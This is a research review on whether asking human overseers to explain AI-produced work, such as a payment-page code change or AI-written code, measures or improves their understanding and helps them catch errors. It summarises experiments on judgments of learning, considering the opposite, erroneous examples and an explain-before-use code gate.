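Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which people study pairs of words and rate how likely they are to remember each pair. *A meta-analysis and systematic review of reactivity to judgements of learning* (Double, Birney and Walker, 2018) found that making these ratings had no significant effect on memory overall ($g = 0.05$) but improved memory for related pairs, such as "dog" and "bone" ($g = 0.32$).

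A newer meta-analysis, *Do immediate judgments of learning alter memory performance?* (2025), covered 175 experiments with 15,079 adults. It put the overall effect on memory at 0.22, with a gain of 0.44 for related pairs and a small loss of 0.09 for unrelated ones. There were signs that positive results were more likely to be published, so the true benefit may be smaller.

One theory is that people rate a word pair by thinking about how the two words are connected, which helps them remember the pair if the words are related. However, Ingendahl and Undorf (2026), in *Are restudy decisions reactively altered by judgments of learning?*, still describe the causes as poorly understood.

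Ratings seem to have much less effect when people learn from a text, which is closer to an overseer's task. Ariel, Karpicke and colleagues (2020), in *Do Judgments of Learning Directly Enhance Learning of Educational Materials?*, ran five experiments with 703 people. Those who rated their understanding of each section scored about 3 percentage points higher than those who only read the text, a difference that could easily be chance. Hausman and Kubik (2023), in *Delayed Metacomprehension Judgments Do Not Directly Improve Learning from Texts*, also found no significant benefit when people made their ratings after reading the whole text and were tested a week later.

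The ratings in the experiments by Ariel and colleagues were also poor measures of understanding. Among people who only read and rated the text, the average gamma correlation between ratings and later answers ranged from $-0.06$ to 0.22, where 0 means that the ratings were no better than guesses. So a colleague who asks the overseer for a rating will barely change her understanding, but he won't learn much about it either.

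Asking people to rate their own learning can also make it worse. In *Judgments of learning impair rule-based discovery* (Double, Tran and Goldwater, 2025), 63 people learned to sort displays of three vertical lines into two categories. In one category, the lines became steadily longer or shorter across the display, and in the other they did not. The colours of the lines were a more obvious but less reliable clue. After each answer, about half of the participants rated how well they expected to do on a later test. When the colours no longer gave any clue to the category, the participants who had made these ratings did worse than the others ($d = 0.68$).

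A second experiment had a similar result when participants received no hint about what to look for. In a third, with 200 people, the colours were useless from the start, and both groups got 56 percent right. The ratings had apparently encouraged people to rely on the easy clue when there was one. Explaining had the opposite effect in the robot experiments, where it made people more likely to find the less obvious rule.

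Reactivity can also differ from person to person. In one of their own experiments, Double and Birney asked people to rate their confidence after each question on a reasoning test. This made no difference on average, because it raised the scores of people who were confident in their reasoning and lowered the scores of those who weren't. An explain-back check that seems to have no effect on a team could likewise be helping some overseers and harming others.

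### What goes into one score

A simple model of an explanation score has four parts:

$$\text{score} = \text{prior understanding} + \text{gain from explaining} + \text{verbal skill} + \text{error}$$

Prior understanding is what the overseer understood when the colleague asked his question, and the gain is what she worked out while answering. Verbal skill is the points she wins or loses because she speaks better or worse than average. Error covers everything else, such as a generous grader or a lucky guess.

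Here are three overseers with the same score (all the figures are invented):

| | Prior understanding | Gain | Verbal skill | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 65 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Dan | 45 | 20 | 5 | 0 | 70 |
| Eva | 50 | 0 | 15 | 5 | 70 |

Carla understood the change fairly well before the check. Dan worked much of it out while explaining it. Eva speaks well and had a generous grader. After the check, Carla's understanding is at 70, Dan's at 65 and Eva's at 50, but the colleague sees only their scores, which are all 70.

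He can't work out four unknown numbers from one total. A second grader would reduce the error, and so would asking for explanations of several changes. But Eva would still speak well each time, and Dan would still work things out as he went. The 1989 physics study had the same problem, since the researchers treated students' explanations both as a measure of understanding and as a way of learning.

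The model is also too simple because its parts affect one another. An overseer needs some prior understanding to work anything out, and one who speaks well may find it easier to reason aloud. A gain measured in one team may therefore not apply to a team that knows more or less about payments.

### Comparing people who explain with people who don't

To separate what people gain by explaining from what they already understood, a manager needs to know how people do without explaining. Suppose 100 overseers read the change to the shop page for ten minutes. The manager then randomly assigns 50 of them to explain it and the other 50 to spend the same time rereading it.

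Afterwards, everyone takes the same independent test, with questions such as "What does the customer see if the bank refuses the card?" The answers take only a few words, so verbal skill matters little. The person who marks them doesn't know who explained. Suppose the explainers average 62 points and the others 50.

Because the manager assigned people at random, prior understanding and verbal skill should roughly cancel out when he subtracts one average from the other:

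$$(\text{prior understanding} + \text{gain}) - \text{prior understanding} = 62 - 50 = 12$$

Explaining added 12 points compared with rereading. If the standard deviation of the scores is 20, the margin of error is about 8 points either way, so the true gain could be from about 4 to 20 points. The 12 points are also an average, so the manager can't subtract them from Dan's score to find out what Dan understood beforehand.

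This calculation doesn't use the explanation scores, so it can't show whether a good explanation is a sign of understanding. Even if the best explainers also did best on the test, that would show only that the explanations reflected what people understood by the time they finished explaining.

### Testing people beforehand

The manager could measure prior understanding with a pretest, but a pretest can be reactive too. If it asks about refused cards, overseers may look for them in the code or mention them in their explanations when they otherwise wouldn't have.

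The Solomon four-group design deals with this by giving the pretest to only half of the people. As Trochim, in *Hybrid Experimental Designs*, explains, two of the four groups receive the treatment and two do not, and one group of each pair takes a pretest. Here the treatment is explaining. The average scores on the later test might be:

| | Explained | Did not explain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
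| No pretest | 62 | 50 | 12 |
| Pretest | 70 | 54 | 16 |

The pretest alone added 4 points, and explaining alone added 12. If the effects were additive, people who did both would have averaged 66. They averaged 70, so the pretest may have made explaining more useful, perhaps by showing people what to explain.

The manager should be careful with those last 4 points, because with 50 people in each group and a standard deviation of 20, their margin of error is about 11 points. The CBU statistics Wiki's *Solomon's four group design* recommends first checking whether the effect of the treatment depends on the pretest. For a difference this small, that check would need far more than 200 overseers.

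The pretest also helps the manager judge the explanations. In the group that took the pretest and then explained, the manager can compare each person's explanation score with their pretest and later test scores. If the explanation scores match the later test scores much more closely than they match the pretest scores, the explanations are probably a better guide to what people understood after explaining than before.

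Ariel and colleagues used a similar four-group layout in their last experiment, with 260 people. Everyone read a text about minerals. One group did nothing else, one also rated their understanding, one answered questions and saw the correct answers, and one did both. The groups averaged 41, 47, 58 and 67 percent on the final test, in that order. Compared with only reading, rating alone made no significant difference, but answering questions added 17 points.

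The practice questions were the same as those on the final test, so those 17 points are weak evidence that people could apply what they had learned. But they show how badly a pretest could distort an experiment if it gave people the answers and the later test repeated its questions. The manager should use different questions in the two tests and withhold the answers until the end.

### When prior understanding matters

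An overseer only needs to understand a change by the time she approves it. So if Dan learned most of what he knows about the change by explaining it, the check still worked. The colleague still needs to watch out for people like Eva, whose score overstates what she understands even after the check.

Prior understanding matters when a manager checks a sample of approvals to judge the rest. Suppose overseers make 1,000 approvals a month, and the manager asks for explanations of 100 picked at random. Assume for simplicity that verbal skill and error average out to zero. As in the experiment, understanding averages 62 among people who explain and 50 among people who don't, with a standard deviation of 20.

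Suppose also that the scores follow a bell curve and that an overseer needs at least 60 points to catch a serious fault. Then about 54 percent of the people in the sample reach 60, compared with only about 31 percent of the others. The manager would conclude that overseers understood about 490 of the 900 unchecked approvals well enough, when the true number is about 280.

Asking for the explanation after the approval doesn't solve this problem, because the overseer's score still includes what she worked out while explaining, after she had made her decision. The manager could subtract the average gain from explaining if an experiment had already measured it for similar people and changes. Or he could give the sampled overseers the short test instead of asking them to explain, though the test might also teach them something.

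The bias may be small if overseers explain from memory and without warning, because people who taught without warning gained almost nothing from it on average.

Once overseers have been warned that they may have to explain any approval, they probably read the sampled changes no more carefully than the others, as long as they can't tell which ones the manager will pick. But the results would no longer show how well they read before the warning.

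### Second and third tries

If someone fails a check, a colleague will often let them try again. How much a pass is worth then depends on what happens between the tries.

In the earlier example, 60 of 100 reviewers understood the change. Of those 60, 85 percent passed the check, and 35 percent of the other 40 also passed, so a reviewer who passed had a 78 percent chance of having understood the change.

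Now suppose that everyone gets up to three tries, nobody learns anything between them, and each result is independent of the last. A person who doesn't understand the change has a 65 percent chance of failing each try, so the chance of passing at least once is

$$1 - 0.65^3 \approx 0.73$$

Nearly everyone who understands the change passes at least once, because $1 - 0.15^3 \approx 0.997$. The chance that someone who passes understands the change is therefore

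$$P(\text{understands} \mid \text{passes}) = \frac{0.60 \times 0.997}{0.60 \times 0.997 + 0.40 \times 0.725} \approx 0.67$$

With two more tries, the check also passes the 9 people who understood the change but failed the first time, along with 15 more people who don't understand it. Failing all three tries is much stronger evidence of not understanding than failing once, because someone who fails all three has only about a 2 percent chance of understanding the change.

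Real tries are rarely independent. Eva will probably speak well every time, and someone who struggles to put things into words will probably struggle again. If everyone got the same result on every try, extra tries would make no difference and the figure for a pass would still be 78 percent. If nobody learns anything, the true figure is probably between 67 and 78 percent.

Feedback can make a pass stronger or weaker evidence of understanding. Suppose the colleague tells people who fail, "You need to mention refused cards." This tells them what to say without helping them understand it. Suppose it also raises the chance that someone who doesn't understand will pass the next try from 35 to 70 percent. Then the chance that someone who passes within three tries understands is only 61 percent, barely above the 60 percent the colleague could have assumed without any check.

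Suppose instead that he works through a refused payment with them, and that after each failure half of those who didn't understand the change now do. With the original pass rates, the results are:

| | Pass and understand | Pass without understanding | Chance of understanding after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One try | 51 | 14 | 78% |
| Three tries, no learning | 60 | 29 | 67% |
| Three tries, coaching on wording | 60 | 38 | 61% |
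| Three tries, teaching | 76 | 20 | 79% |

Teaching makes up for the loss from the extra tries. It also means that about 77 people understand the change instead of 60, a gain that the value of a pass doesn't reflect. But teaching can't help the 14 people who passed on the first try without understanding the change, because nobody knew they needed it.

The colleague may not be able to tell whether he has taught someone or only coached them, since both kinds of feedback can lead to a better answer to the same question. He can find out more by asking a different question. After talking about refused cards, for example, he could ask what the customer sees if the connection drops before the bank replies. Someone who has only learned to mention refused cards will probably have trouble answering.

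## Does explaining an answer help people notice that it is wrong?

Explaining an answer can help people notice that it is wrong, but probably only if they are asked how it could fail, or are asked to explain it in a way that leaves open whether it is right. People who explain why an answer is right tend to believe it more, even when it is wrong.

Most research on self-explanation doesn't address this problem, because students usually explain material that is correct. McEldoon and colleagues mention an experiment in which learners had to explain how an expert knew the answer to a problem, which assumes that the expert did know it. The biology pupils could also trust their passage about blood circulation, so believing it more firmly did them no harm. But an overseer has to decide whether the AI's work is correct. If explaining makes her more confident in whatever she explains, it will mislead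 her whenever the AI is wrong.

### Firefighters who never existed

Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, tested whether people who have explained a claim still believe it after they lose the evidence for it. In their second experiment, 60 Stanford undergraduates read booklets about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter, which included each firefighter's answers to a test of whether he preferred risky or cautious choices. The successful firefighter preferred risk in half of the booklets and caution in the other half.

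A third of the students wrote an explanation of the link between risk and success, and then learned that the researchers had made up both firefighters. Another third learned this without having explained anything. The rest neither explained the link nor learned that it was made up. All the students then estimated how often good and bad firefighters would make the risky choice on new questions. The table shows their average estimate for good firefighters minus their average estimate for bad ones, in percentage points:

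| What the students did | Had read that risk-takers succeed | Had read that cautious people succeed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned the cases were made up | +42 | −39 | 81 |
| Explained the link, then learned the truth | +37 | −31 | 68 |
| Learned the truth without explaining | +26 | −10 | 36 |

If the students had discarded the false evidence completely, the gap would have been about zero. The gap was nearly twice as large among those who had explained the link as among those who hadn't. The effect of explaining was statistically significant when the researchers combined this measure with two others, although each cell of the table had only ten students. No group explained the link without later learning the truth, so explaining may have strengthened the belief from the start, made it harder to give up, or both.

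The students' explanations suggest why the belief survived. Students who had read that risk-takers succeed often described a brave firefighter saving people while a cautious one stood by. Those who had read the opposite described a careful firefighter weighing the dangers while a reckless one rushed in. Both stories are plausible without any evidence from the two cases. Several students worried that the experiment would fail because they thought nobody could be persuaded of the opposite link.

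Anderson and colleagues point out that keeping such a belief can be reasonable, since explaining a link may remind someone of good reasons for it. But the two groups ended up with opposite beliefs, so at least one was wrong.

In an earlier experiment with 70 students, some explained the link by giving a general cause, while others only restated what the two cases showed. Those who gave a cause held on to their belief more after learning the truth. This is awkward for explain-back checks, because a colleague would give the causal answer a higher mark. The result is only a correlation, however, and it was weaker and not significant in the second experiment. Students who already found the link convincing may also have found it easier to think of a cause.

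An overseer could be in a similar position. She might explain how the change to the shop page protects customers whose cards are refused, approve the change, and then learn that the AI's test results came from a different version of the page. Her explanation would still make sense, so she might not go back and check the code.

### Assuming that a claim is true

Koehler reviewed experiments like this one in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) and found that people who explain or imagine a possibility become more confident that it is true. He argued that this happens because they have to temporarily assume it is true to see how well it accounts for the evidence. This assumption changes how they picture the problem, how they weigh evidence and what information they look for, and it leads them to neglect other possibilities.

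On this account, being asked to explain an answer is part of the reason people miss that it is wrong. An overseer who is asked "Why does the page show the message only after the bank approves the payment?" may assume that the page works as intended. She could answer without considering that the code might accept any reply from the bank. Tešić and Hahn add that people are more likely to believe simple explanations, and the AI's summary of a change is usually simple.

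Having to give reasons can also make people's judgements less discerning. In one experiment, people judged how analogous two stories were. Those who had to give reasons were worse at telling real analogies from superficial similarities.

But giving reasons doesn't always have this effect. In another experiment, having to justify how they reached their judgements lowered people's confidence and didn't change their accuracy. Justifying how one reached an answer doesn't require assuming that the answer is right, which may be why confidence didn't rise.

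### Considering the opposite

As a remedy, Anderson and colleagues suggested having people think of explanations for the opposite of what they believed. Lord, Preston and Lepper (1984) tested a version of this in *Considering the opposite*, using two experiments with a total of 150 participants. One experiment was about people's tendency to find new evidence on a social issue more convincing if it supports their side. The other was about their tendency to look for confirmation when checking a first impression of someone's personality.

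In each experiment, the researchers told some people to consider the opposite, gave others materials that made the opposite possibility easier to notice, and asked a third group to be as fair and unbiased as possible. In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more than trying to be fair did.

Many people probably want to be fair but never think of the alternative. If so, telling an overseer to "review this change carefully" won't help much. She may already believe she is being careful, and she still needs to consider a specific way the change could be wrong.

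Listing counterarguments also helps experts. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer studied anchoring, in which a number people have just seen pulls their own estimate towards it. In a real-world setting, the number affected experts' estimates less when they listed arguments against it. In other experiments, people were less overconfident when they evaluated each possible answer separately.

All of these experiments measured bias or confidence. An unbiased overseer can still miss a fault if she doesn't know what one would look like.

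### Explaining answers known to be wrong

Research on mistakes in mathematics comes closer to this question. LearnLab's page *Corrective self-explanation* describes an experiment by Siegler (2002) on equality problems such as 3 + 4 = __ + 2, where many children answer 7. Children who explained both why right answers were right and why wrong answers were wrong learned more than children who explained only right answers.

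One possible reason, according to Siegler and Chen, is that someone explaining why a correct step is correct can rely on the answer in front of them, while someone explaining why a step is wrong has to work out when the method applies and when it doesn't. For example, a child who explains why 7 is wrong has to say something about the 2 on the other side of the equals sign.

Students need some knowledge to do this. Große and Renkl (2007) gave learners worked examples in probability. Learners who knew little beforehand did better with only correct examples, while those who knew more did better when half of the examples contained mistakes. Beege, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Learning programming from erroneous worked-examples*, gave 128 students code with syntax errors, logic errors, both or neither. The faulty examples helped students who already knew more and made no difference to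 the others.

Not every study fits this pattern. *The influence of the order and congruency of correct and erroneous worked examples* (2022) cites an experiment by Barbieri and Booth (2016) in which only students with less prior knowledge benefited from faulty examples. But that experiment compared faulty examples with a mixture of correct examples and ordinary problems, so it doesn't show that beginners learn more from faulty examples than from correct ones. Other studies found no benefit from faulty examples, and one found harm.

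Faulty examples seem useful, but mostly alongside correct ones. The 2022 review names seven studies that compared a mixture of correct and faulty examples with correct examples alone, and students learned more from the mixture in six of them. *To err is human, to explain and correct is divine* reports an experiment with over 100 students in each group, in which those who worked with interactive faulty examples did better on a delayed test than those who solved problems. UMPI's *Wrong answers, right learning*, from a university teaching site, summarises a review of 40 studies which found that the benefit depends on students' prior knowledge, the help they receive and the difficulty of the task.

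The 2022 paper also reports its own experiment, in which 83 university students saw a faulty and a correct example of a mental arithmetic method. The order of the examples made no difference to what they learned, but students who saw the faulty one first judged their own performance more accurately. People who see a mistake early may realize that the material is harder than it looks.

In nearly all of this research, however, the students knew which examples were wrong, so they learned from the mistakes without having to find them. An overseer isn't told whether the AI's change is wrong, and finding the mistake is the hard part of her job. The closest classroom evidence comes from an experiment with 75 algebra students, some of whom used a textbook that included correct, incorrect and incomplete examples. Those who did became better at solving equations and anticipating errors. Anticipating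 errors should help a person find them, but the experiment doesn't show that it did.

### Learning how a robot behaves from its mistakes

Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, applied the idea to understanding a robot. In one task, a taxi robot had to deliver a package across a grid, and driving through mud counted against it. People watched the robot take the best route on several grids and then had to predict what it would do on new ones, such as whether it would go around the mud.

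The 39 participants practised in one of three ways. One group predicted the robot's route, and a second group also explained their predictions. The third group saw a wrong route, based on mistakes people often made in an earlier study. They explained why it was wrong, then gave the right route and explained it.

The three groups predicted the robot's behaviour about equally well, both immediately and a day or so later. The results supported none of the thesis's six hypotheses about the benefits and effort of these methods. Its abstract still suggests that explaining and studying wrong routes helped people remember how the robot behaved. Both of those groups did improve slightly by the second test, while the other group got slightly worse, but the differences could easily be due to chance.

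The study had 12 to 14 people in each group, so it could have missed a useful benefit. Some people also wrote very short or nonsensical explanations and may not have thought much about the wrong routes. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether the method works for machines. It also tested only whether people could predict correct behaviour, not whether they could notice a robot's mistake.

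### Catching errors without rejecting everything

An overseer could catch every error by rejecting everything the AI produces. Researchers therefore need to measure both the share of wrong outputs that people reject and the share of right outputs that they accept.

A check can improve one figure at the expense of the other. Suppose the AI is right a share $p$ of the time. If a check makes people reject an extra share $a$ of its wrong answers and an extra share $b$ of its right ones, the share of correct decisions changes by

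$$(1 - p)a - pb$$

Suppose the AI is right 75 percent of the time, and the check leads people to reject an additional 15 percent of the wrong answers and an additional 5 percent of the right ones. The overall gain is $0.25 \times 0.15 - 0.75 \times 0.05 = 0$. If the AI is right 95 percent of the time, rejecting the same share of wrong answers is worthwhile only if people reject less than an additional 0.8 percent of the right ones. A check that makes people suspicious of every answer therefore becomes harder to justify as AI improves.

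This formula treats both kinds of mistake as equally serious, but for the shop page, approving a faulty change is worse. It may mislead hundreds of customers, while rejecting a sound change wastes some of the overseer's time.

### Justifying each decision about AI advice

*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) is the most direct test of whether explaining helps people catch an AI's errors. Students in a data science course each wrote a short plan for analysing data, and a language model gave them eight suggestions for improving it. The researchers designed four of the suggestions to be bad. One cited a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references, one recommended irrelevant data, one misinterpreted what the results would mean, and one put the main hypothesis after a long background section.

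In the main comparison, 129 students accepted or rejected suggestions, and some also had to write down why. Having to give reasons made students more selective. Those who gave reasons accepted 41 percent of the bad suggestions, compared with 65 percent for the others, but were no less likely to accept good ones (86 percent, compared with 81 percent).

This seems to conflict with the firefighter experiment, but the students there were asked for a different kind of explanation. They had to account for a link that the researchers had led them to see. The data science students could justify either accepting or rejecting a suggestion, so they didn't have to start by assuming it was right.

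The experiment doesn't show that better thinking caused the improvement. Many of the justifications were superficial, and having to write anything may have slowed students down enough to notice a problem. A student could also reject a bad suggestion for a bad reason. Tao and colleagues conclude that requiring a justification reduces uncritical acceptance but doesn't eliminate it, since students still accepted about two in five of the bad suggestions. Half of the suggestions in the experiment were bad, whereas an overseer who sees one bad change in fifty may stop expecting any, and her justifications may become routine.

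### Reading the AI's own explanation

In most experiments on trust in AI, people read an explanation instead of producing one, and the results are mixed. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from a model that was right 60 percent of the time. People who read explanations written by a language model were right 72.5 percent of the time, compared with 48.5 percent for those who saw only the model's answers. Readers of these explanations also recovered from more of the model's errors than people who received any other kind of help.

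*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations made people more likely to follow correct advice but made no significant difference to how often they overrode wrong advice. People's decisions improved overall, so a manager who looked only at that improvement might think the explanations had helped people recognise errors.

The figures from the three experiments are below. They come from very different tasks, so only comparisons within the same experiment are safe:

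| Task and condition | Wrong AI output rejected | Right AI output accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Writing suggestions, no reasons required | 35% | 81% |
| Writing suggestions, reasons required | 59% | 86% |
| Law school questions, with AI explanations | 47.5% | 89.2% |
| Other advice, without AI explanations | 40.0% | 69.9% |
| Other advice, with AI explanations | 37.7% | 74.6% |

People are more likely to notice that an answer is wrong if its explanation is visibly flawed. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people relied less on a model's wrong answers when the accompanying explanations contained inconsistencies. But *AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes earlier research in which an AI gave a correct answer with a faulty explanation, and most people tried to reconcile the two instead of doubting the answer. The same habit would make people more likely to accept a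 wrong answer.

### Questioning the AI

An overseer could also question the AI, which seems more active than reading its explanation. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, had 192 people discuss difficult questions with a language model that was right 75 percent of the time. The participants knew that it was usually, but not always, right. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, much as people do when they consider the opposite.

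Reading both arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong but gave them no overall advantage. The formula above shows how that can happen when an AI is usually right. The participants read the arguments rather than coming up with them, so the result may not apply to an overseer who has to work out for herself how a change could fail.

In a second study, people researched the model's answers online, some with guidance from the model on how to do it. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Confidence like this is a poor reason to stop checking. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) cite earlier experiments in which people who said they were absolutely certain were wrong about 20 percent of the time, and were willing to bet money on their answers.

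Asking the AI more questions doesn't necessarily help people notice a wrong answer either. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed data from an earlier experiment and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. They may have sent more messages because they found the questions harder. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), 77 people worked with a language model whose answers contained planted misinformation. Some of those who relied on it most hesitated and asked follow-up questions but still accepted its answers.

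### "Why is this right?" and "How could this fail?"

There is little direct evidence on whether explaining AI output helps people catch its errors. Of these experiments, only the one on writing suggestions required people to write down their reasons and counted how many errors they caught as a result. None compared asking people why an AI's answer was right with asking how it could be wrong. The case for asking how it could be wrong rests mostly on older experiments about bias and on classroom research in which the mistakes were already labelled. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) adds some support, citing studies in which people relied less on wrong AI answers when given reasons the AI might be wrong than when given reasons it was right.

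Still, the two requests would lead an overseer to different parts of the shop page's code. If a colleague asks her, "Why is it right for the page to wait?", she can talk about refused cards and missing parcels, and everything she says will also be true of the faulty version. If he asks, "How could a customer with a refused card still see 'order placed'?", she has to assume that this happens and look for the cause. She might then notice that the code waits for the bank's reply but never reads it.

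Koehler's account implies that imagining a failure should also make it seem more likely, so an overseer might become convinced of a fault that doesn't exist and reject a sound change. She can avoid that by trying a payment with a card that the bank will refuse, which would also reveal a fault she had failed to imagine.

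## What happens when people must explain AI output before they use it?

Having to explain AI output may make people much better at repairing it. In a trial with 78 novice programmers, those who had to explain AI-written code before using it were later far more likely to fix a bug than those who could use the code freely. But the bug was in a part of the program they had already explained, and an earlier trial of a similar requirement found no clear gain.

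### A gate in front of the code

Sankaranarayanan ran the trial with 78 people, using the five-level scoring scheme for explanations. About two thirds were undergraduates in computer science or related subjects, and the rest had recently finished intensive coding courses. All could write simple programs in JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages, but none had worked professionally with React, the toolkit they had to use.

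They had up to 90 minutes to build a web application in which students log in, browse courses and enrol, and receive a warning if two courses overlap. Sankaranarayanan randomly assigned 26 people to each of three groups:

- One group wrote the code by hand. They could read React's documentation but couldn't use AI.
- Another group could ask a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for code and add it to their program with one click.
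- The third group used the same model, but a gate blocked its code until they had explained it.

The gate was a small program that detected when at least two lines or 50 characters of code appeared at once. It then covered the editor with a request to explain the code's "causal logic" and how it handled state updates. (An application's state is the information it currently holds, such as the list of courses a student has joined.) If people tried to get around the gate by editing the file directly, it reversed their edits.

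A second language model, GPT-4o, graded the explanations. Participants needed at least 3 out of 5 to pass, which required giving a reason. If they scored lower, GPT-4o provided two or three guiding questions that didn't give away the answer, and they tried again until they passed.

On average, people encountered the gate 6.6 times and needed 2.4 attempts to pass it each time. Their first explanation failed in at least half of these cases. Of the rejected attempts, 62 percent only restated something, such as the prompt or variable names, without saying what caused what.

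### Who could repair the bug?

When the building phase ended, Sankaranarayanan switched off the AI and the gate and put a bug into the applications. The altered code no longer waited for the database to confirm an enrolment, and no longer undid the enrolment if the database refused it. A student would see a new course on the screen, but it could vanish when they reloaded the page. Participants had 30 minutes to find and fix the bug without AI.

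| | By hand | Free AI | AI with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on 12 tests of the application | 65% | 92% | 89% |
| Average building time | 88.4 minutes | 48.2 minutes | 64.6 minutes |
| People who fixed the bug | 18 of 26 (69%) | 6 of 26 (23%) | 16 of 26 (62%) |

The two groups with AI built about equally good applications, so testing only the applications would not have revealed that 20 of the 26 people in the group without the gate couldn't fix the bug.

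The gap between the two AI groups is 38 percentage points, with a margin of error from about 14 to 63 points. The gate very probably helped in this trial, but its true benefit could be anywhere from modest to very large.

People who had explained the AI's code scored 8 points lower than people who had written code by hand, though with groups this small the true difference could be anywhere from 33 points lower to 18 points higher. Requiring an explanation seems to have preserved much of the understanding that people get from writing code themselves, without adding to it.

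Even this comparison is uncertain, because the people who worked by hand hadn't finished. According to the paper, they had met only 42 percent of the requirements, and only the two AI groups are confirmed to have had a working enrolment system. If some of the people working by hand had a smaller program to search, the bug may have been easier for them to find.

Sankaranarayanan also calculates each group's "epistemic debt", the gap between what people's software can do and what they can repair themselves. It is 69 points with unrestricted AI and 28 with the gate. Each figure is an average test score minus the percentage of people who fixed the bug. Because a score and a share of people are different kinds of quantity, the plain repair counts are easier to interpret.

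### What the gate cost

The gate added about 16 minutes to the building time, an increase of a third. People typically spent 14 minutes at the gate, or roughly two minutes per piece of code including failed attempts. They still finished 24 minutes sooner than the people who worked by hand.

Across the group, this comes to about 43 extra minutes of work for each additional person who could fix the bug. That time is well spent if the bug would otherwise stop a business for a day and nobody else could fix it, but it is a lot of time if the person will never touch the code again or can ask an AI to repair it. Sankaranarayanan took the AI away to test what people understood, but at work they would usually still have it.

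In a survey afterwards, 72 percent of those who had used the gate said they had at first seen it as annoying or an obstacle. But of the 16 who fixed the bug, 64 percent said the gate was the only reason they knew where to look.

### The question pointed to the bug

That last figure is also a reason for doubt, because the gate's questions always covered state updates and the bug was a faulty state update. The scoring scheme's example of a passing explanation was about waiting for the database's confirmation, which is the step Sankaranarayanan removed to create the bug. Many participants had probably worked out much of the repair before they saw the fault.

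The trial therefore shows that people can repair something they recently had to explain, but not that they understood the rest of the application any better. A bug in the part that detects overlapping courses would have been a fairer test, because no gate question specifically covered it. In the tax-law experiment, prompts about principles left students worse at carrying out procedures, which suggests that the gate might even have drawn attention away from other parts of the application.

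If an overseer's colleague already knows which failure would do the most damage, he can ask her about it, and she will probably be better prepared for it. But he can't count on one question to prepare her for failures that nobody has thought of.

The repair test also came straight after the building phase, so it is unclear whether the gated group would have kept its lead for a month. The participants were novices, who may have had more to gain than most from reading the code closely. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (Zi, Li and colleagues, 2025), 32 beginners succeeded on only 32.5 percent of tasks that tested whether they understood AI-written code. Sankaranarayanan accepts that the gate could be nothing but extra work for experts, who may already understand the code.

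### How much understanding is there to save?

An explain-back check can restore only what people lose by letting an AI write the code. In Sankaranarayanan's trial, 69 percent of those who worked by hand fixed the bug, compared with 23 percent of those who could use AI freely. Other experiments have found smaller losses.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 programmers, more than half of whom had been coding for at least seven years. They had 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. None of them had used Trio before. Half could ask an AI assistant that could write the entire solution, and the other half could use only the instructions and web searches. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI.

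Those who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point scale ($d = 0.74$). The paper reports this as a 17 percent difference, though it is closer to 15. A summary by Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the work, gives averages in its text of 50 percent for the AI group and 67 percent for the others, but its chart shows about 50 and 65. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The people without AI had run into more errors during the tasks, typically three rather than one, and had solved them on their own, which may have taught them how. The AI group wasn't significantly faster.

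Nobody in this experiment had to explain anything. But Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

| What people did with the AI | Number of people | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a few questions, then left the coding to it | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it check and fix their code again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
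| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

People in the last three rows scored about as well as those without AI, or better. Two of these three approaches let the AI write code, so it seems possible to have AI write code and still understand it. Sankaranarayanan found something similar in the group with free AI, where the six people who fixed the bug had asked the model for an average of 4.2 explanations each, compared with 0.4 among those who failed.

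These patterns have the same weakness as the first study of self-explanation, because the participants chose how to work. The groups are also tiny, and the 86 percent is an average of two people. The participants asked for explanations instead of giving them. If asking was what helped, a gate that required a good question about the code might work as well as a gate that required an explanation, but neither study tested this.

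Some people set themselves a rule like this. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026) quotes a student who rewrote AI-generated code and made sure to understand it before using it. The paper concludes that such students avoided a gap in their understanding, but this conclusion relies on the students' own reports.

The loss was smaller again in an experiment with small, self-contained tasks. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) reports results from 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each wrote one short piece of code alone and another with an AI chatbot, and read only the description of a third. They then looked for errors that the researchers had planted in all three. They found 88.5 percent of the errors in the code they had written alone, 80 percent in the code they had written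 with AI, and 67 percent in the code they had not seen before.

The participants also found errors faster in their own code, by about 22 percent per error after adjusting for differences between people and tasks. But the AI had saved them an average of ten minutes of programming, and searching its code for errors took only half a minute longer than searching their own. For code this short, an explain-back check would take more time than it could save in the search, so it would make sense only if missing an error had serious consequences.

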